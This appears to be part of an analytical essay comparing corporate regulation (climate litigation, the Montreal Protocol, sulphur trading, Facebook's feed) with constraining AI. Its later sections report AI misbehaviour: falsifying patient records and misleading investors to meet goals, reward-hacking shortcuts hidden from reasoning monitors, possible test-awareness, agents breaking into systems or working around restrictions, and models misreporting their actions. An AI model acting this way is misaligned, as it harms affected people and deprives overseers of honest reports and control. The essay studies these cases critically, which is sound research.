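European courts have gone further, but not consistently. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, a ruling that AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) describes as historic at the time. An appeal court threw out the order in 2024. Milieudefensie (2026), the environmental group that brought the case, says the appeal judges accepted that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions but would not set a percentage. Shell argues that lawmakers, not courts, should set such limits. The Dutch Supreme Court is expected to decide in the second or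 third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).

Chambers also reports that in May 2026 Germany's highest civil court refused to take on such a role in cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. A month later a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce by burning its oil and gas, according to Sarliève's *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (2026).

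### Russell's report on solar geoengineering

As further evidence of the fossil-fuel industry's power, Russell described a National Academies meeting he had just attended on ways to control the climate, such as reflecting sunlight back into space. He said the consensus there was that such systems were too dangerous to develop because fossil-fuel companies would use them as leverage to keep burning carbon, not because of unexpected side effects.

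Russell may have reported the mood of one meeting correctly, but the Academies' report on the subject, *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), reached a different conclusion. It recommended a US research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years, with public oversight and "exit ramps" for ending research that proved too risky. It said the programme should not aim at deployment. It also discussed the worry that research would weaken the will to cut emissions, but treated this as one concern among many, along with effects on rainfall, ozone and international relations.

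### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The manufacturers disputed the science and formed a lobby group. As late as March 1988 the head of DuPont, the largest producer, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after a new scientific review, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

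In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. According to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

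The Montreal Protocol is close to what LeCun had in mind. It allows its members to speed up existing cuts without ratifying a new agreement, so they could quickly tighten the first limits, which were inadequate. Enforcement has also worked when tested. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again within a few years.

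The treaty also had a gap like the one in the coffee robot's objective. Many firms replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. The original limits did not cover them, and governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

### Sulphur dioxide from US power stations

Sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power stations causes acid rain and damages lungs. Electricity and coal companies helped defeat bills to limit it throughout the 1980s. In 1990 Congress capped the emissions and required each power station to hold an allowance for every ton it released. Firms that could cut emissions cheaply sold their spare allowances to others.

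Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reviewed the results in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013). Sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations fell 36%, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though electricity generation from coal rose by a quarter. The law did not cause the whole drop, because cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming economical for power stations farther east, and some of them would have switched to it anyway.

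Firms had little reason to cheat. Monitors in their smokestacks measured emissions continuously, and a firm without enough allowances paid $2,000 for each excess ton, while an allowance usually cost less than $200 in the early years. Congress had also reduced opposition by giving firms most of the allowances free. This resembles the suggestion that designers might have to buy out a machine that resists correction.

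### Comparing the cases

| | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | CFCs | Sulphur dioxide from US power stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the harm | Emissions easy to measure; damage spread over the world and over centuries | Production easy to count; ozone loss directly measurable | Continuous monitoring at each smokestack |
| Cost of substitutes | High for decades, now much lower | Modest | Modest: low-sulphur coal or filters |
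| Firms' political power | Very great | Moderate | Great, especially in coal states |
| Time to correction | Over 60 years since the 1965 warning, and unfinished | 13 years to a treaty, 22 to a ban in rich countries | About 10 years of debate, then 5 to the first cuts |
| Can the damage be undone? | Largely not for centuries | Yes, over several decades | Lakes and soils partly recover; lost lives do not |

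Russell said that governments can correct a measurable harm unless the offender is too powerful. The comparison fits that explanation, but it fits equally well if the cost of substitutes made the difference. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels are most of what an oil company sells, and they still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so the industry has more reason to fight a law and more customers who will take its side. Three cases are not enough to separate the effect of political power from the effect of costly substitutes.

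These cases also cannot show how often law succeeds, because Russell chose a famous failure, and the ozone treaty and the sulphur market are well known because they worked. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to list corporate harms without knowing how each one ended, and even that list would omit harms nobody has noticed.

### What corporations can show about AI

In the column that the NZ Herald reprinted, Russell also called the fossil-fuel industry "a machine that has human components but functions as a machine". He blamed shareholder capitalism, under which companies are supposed to maximize returns regardless of what else people value.

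Economists have long doubted that firms maximize anything so strictly. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that managers look for results that are good enough, and Richard Cyert and James March described the firm in 1963 as a coalition of people with conflicting goals. Owners can also change a firm's goals. In 2021 a small investment fund that wanted ExxonMobil to prepare for a low-carbon economy persuaded other shareholders to elect three new directors. These points weaken Russell's description of the corporation more than his argument, which depends only on firms usually putting profit first when the stakes are high, as the oil companies usually did.

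More importantly, a corporation is made up of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or testify in court. Supran and colleagues could do their study only because Exxon's scientists wrote memos that others kept and published. The memos did not stop the company, since most of its employees went along with its policy, but they gave the public a way to find out. An AI system that did the same work without people would have no such witnesses, although its developers could record everything it did.

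Large groups of people are not much cleverer than their cleverest members. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played together over the internet against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and lost. An oil company faces rivals, journalists and regulators about as capable as it is, whereas the machines Russell worries about would be more capable than anyone trying to restrain them. He could reply that his case is stronger because companies of merely human ability held off regulation for decades, but that follows only if they did it by being clever. To the extent that they succeeded because they had money, jobs to offer and customers who wanted cheap fuel, a machine without those advantages might do worse.

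Speed makes AI harder to govern. Even the ozone treaty, a model of quick correction, took 13 years from the first warning. That was fast enough because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer can recover. Software can act in seconds and run in many copies at once, so a similar delay could do far more harm. Some of its harms are also much harder to measure than a gas, as Russell said in the thread.

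In other ways AI should be easier to constrain than corporations. Engineers can run the same system through thousands of trials before releasing it, which no legislature can do with a company. They can also alter or withdraw it without winning a vote. An AI system has no shareholders to compensate and no right to give money to candidates, but the companies that build AI do have shareholders, and can lobby and pay for political campaigns. They can use these means to oppose any law that would require them to test or withdraw their systems, so in this respect the record of the oil companies applies to them directly, whether or not a corporation resembles a machine.

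## Experiments and incidents: whether added constraints hold in AI systems

LeCun and Russell both used Facebook's feed as an example in 2019. LeCun said the company had corrected the feed's objective when harm appeared, and Russell answered that the need for a correction proved the first objective wrong. Documents made public in 2021 describe the results of the correction.

### Facebook's feed

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing "the goal I give our product teams". The feed had favoured content people would find relevant, and would now favour "meaningful social interactions". Engineers turned the phrase into a score that gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment.

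In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the Wall Street Journal a large set of internal documents. They showed that Facebook's own researchers had found that the new score inadvertently rewarded posts that made people angry, because people often comment on such posts. Publishers and political parties noticed. One Polish party told Facebook that half of its posts had been negative before the change and 80% were negative afterwards. Facebook replied that political division had many causes and was older than the change.

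Facebook took about three years to remove the extra weight it had given the angry emoji, although the edit was as easy as LeCun would have expected. According to the Washington Post, the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation. Facebook lowered the emoji's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and used Facebook as much as before. Zuckerberg was more reluctant when a correction might reduce engagement. According to notes from a 2020 meeting, he would not extend one such fix beyond posts on politics and health if it materially lowered the interaction score.

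Meta, formerly Facebook, has also reversed a correction. It began showing people less political content in 2021, and in January 2025 Zuckerberg said it would bring that content back.

The feed's effect on people's politics is less clear. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, ran an experiment on about 23,000 Facebook users around the 2020 US election. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by score. That group spent less time on Facebook and saw fewer uncivil posts but more from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. Critics later noted that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment, so the ordinary feed was probably cleaner than usual. The experiment also compared ranking with no ranking, so it did not test the effect of the 2018 change to the score.

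Courts and regulators have so far let Meta set the score itself. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for failing to comply. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, a negligible sum for either company, to a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child.

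The feed had no way to resist an edit, so it is weak evidence about machines that might protect their objectives. It does show that an owner with full technical control over an objective can still leave a known fault in place for years.

### Rules that compete with a goal

Researchers have since tested language models by giving them a rule and a task that is easier to complete if they break the rule. The rule is usually text that the model reads before it starts, so it works more like a statute than like a penalty in an objective. Whether the model obeys depends on its earlier training.

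In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told twelve models to act as a company's purchasing assistant, keep costs down and recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver. The researchers varied how the prompt described a state regulation on such certificates and ran each version 25 times.

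When the researchers told the twelve models that the state "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten complied in every run and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of runs. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied in every run, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

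Becker's firm would break the rule if there were no fine. It would also break it under the small fine unless an audit were certain, because that fine only equals the saving from the cheapest supplier. But the models obeyed most when there was no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. Similarly, telling some models the penalty appears to have led them to weigh the fine against the saving instead of treating the rule as an obligation. However, the prompt gave the size of the fine and the low chance of an audit together, so some models may have taken weak enforcement as a sign that the rule did not matter much.

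A deadline had a larger effect. The table shows how often each of five models complied, as a percentage of runs. In the last two columns, the prompt mentioned the regulation in neutral terms, without the word "requires", and the employee said the purchase was urgent.

| Model | "Requires", no fine mentioned | "Requires", small fine | Neutral wording, small fine, deadline | The same, plus an order to follow all laws |
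|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 9 | 45 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 0 | 8 |

The order told the assistant to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user asked. It made Qwen fully compliant, but three of the twelve models still never complied. Across all the kinds of pressure tested, the order raised Grok's compliance by 76 percentage points and GLM's by only 7. Clearer wording therefore helps, but a company would have to test its own model to know how much.

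Okamoto and colleagues also give overall compliance rates, from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These rates make rule-breaking look more common than it was, because a third of the prompts said that the rule was not mandatory, so an assistant that chose the cheap supplier in those runs broke no rule.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested models on longer tasks in which breaking a rule required deliberate action. They wrote 40 scenarios, each with a role, ethical or legal rules and a performance target. In one, the model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a medical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the records of the other 25 so they would pass.

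The twelve models broke the rules in between 0% and 62.8% of their runs, and most did so in at least a quarter. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, with no violations in 80 runs, and Grok 4.20 had the highest. Current training methods can therefore produce low rates, although 40 scenarios are too few to show that a model never breaks the rules. Newer models were not reliably safer than the ones they replaced. Violation rates fell in five of nine product families and rose in four, but only the increases in Grok and GPT were too large to attribute to chance.

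Few of the violations came from ignorance of the rules. When Li and colleagues later showed each model a record of its own violations, most models called more than 80% of them unethical. Violations also depended on the setting. Models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a paper for a journal, but in only 4.5% when preparing a very similar report for a grant application. In *PropensityBench* (2025), how readily some models used a forbidden tool likewise depended on whether its name sounded harmful.

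Li and colleagues conclude that developers should train models to treat rules as limits on which plans they may consider, rather than as penalties to weigh against success. This is close to LeCun's idea of guardrails. The wording of such a guardrail also matters, because in some of Li and colleagues' scenarios a model could pass an automatic check without doing what the check was meant to ensure.

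In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe simulations in which the same model behaved very differently from one run to the next. A fictional founder was closing a start-up and wanted to keep investors from learning about a payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the misleading notices and removed the payment from a file, but refused to invent board approval for it. In another, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, found more evidence of fraud and then warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so their results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

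In all these tests, a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, and then behave differently in actual use. This problem will probably grow as models improve. OpenAI reports that its models now reason more about how people are testing or grading them. Okamoto and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by setting their test in an ordinary office chat, and Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested, but neither method can rule out that the model suspected a test.

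### A penalty on written reasoning

In the purchasing experiment, 96% of the violations came with reasoning that mentioned the regulation. An auditor who read the reasoning could have caught nearly all of them. A result Google published in October 2026 suggests that a badly placed penalty can remove this kind of evidence.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. During training they sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In one small training run, separate from any product, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Wording about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who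 checked only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the number rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently, which is roughly four times as many. This estimate is rough because the 26% is the rise in solution features that tend to go with shortcuts, not in shortcuts themselves. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

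A law that fined companies for memos admitting pollution, but not for the pollution itself, would have a similar effect. Companies would write fewer memos like the ones that revealed what Exxon knew.

The comparison with a company fails in two ways. First, someone in the company would have to decide to stop writing memos and could later testify about it, whereas training makes whatever scored well more likely, so a model can stop mentioning shortcuts without anyone, including the model, having planned to hide them. Second, Google could compare two similar runs to see what the penalty had done, which legislators cannot do. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

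Exempting a model's reasoning from penalties may not be enough to keep cheating visible there. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small-scale experiments, describes models that were penalized only when they admitted a kind of cheating in their final answers. The models stopped admitting it in their reasoning too.

Anthropic has had an accident similar to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, at least the second such mistake at the company. LeCun's remedy depends on engineers seeing the effects of a bad objective, and this mistake makes those effects harder to see. The mistake could be more serious with more capable models, which would presumably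 be better at completing a shortcut without writing about it, but we cannot tell how much more serious from one small run.

### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, without a person directing the attack. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

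These cases show that models sometimes put a task ahead of a restriction outside simulations too. How often this happens is unknown, because the companies have not said how many similar runs went well and nobody can count unnoticed incidents. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, and the incident took two months to detect and report. The harm was slight, but there might be less time to correct a mistake by a more capable system.

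LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable" and blamed on poor human oversight and system design (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He added that many AI companies do not understand cybersecurity.

LeCun is probably right that better barriers would have prevented the break-in. But the break-in also fits Russell's standard example of the danger, an agent that does what people asked and causes harm they forgot to rule out. If LeCun's account is correct, some leading AI companies have been as careless as the designers he dismissed as incompetent in 2019.

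LeCun's better reply to the experiments is that language models have no built-in objective of the kind he proposes, so one that ignores a rule in its instructions does not refute his design. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, but nobody can test whether the guardrails he proposes hold until someone builds a capable machine that has them. Facebook's feed is in one respect a closer test than any language model, because engineers wrote its objective as numbers and could change them directly. They still had trouble choosing numbers that captured what they meant by a meaningful interaction.

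OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra supports LeCun's expectation that developers will catch bad designs. The model had become less prone to laziness, but Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, reports that it had also become less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found both problems in testing before the planned October launch, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

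Correcting one fault in a model can also introduce another. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, use language models to value companies. They found that a recent OpenAI model that was supposed to flatter users less had also become more pessimistic about financial markets, which they assume nobody intended. This is a single observation, but side effects of this kind led them to argue for laws on how people use AI, because they do not expect the technology itself to offer guarantees.

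Catching GPT-6.1 Astra required tests it did not pass by deception and a company willing to act on the results. Future models may be harder to catch if they become better at recognizing tests. Russell said of the cancellation, "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, whose headline attributes that doubt to him. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Russell made much the same complaint about Facebook's feed in 2019.
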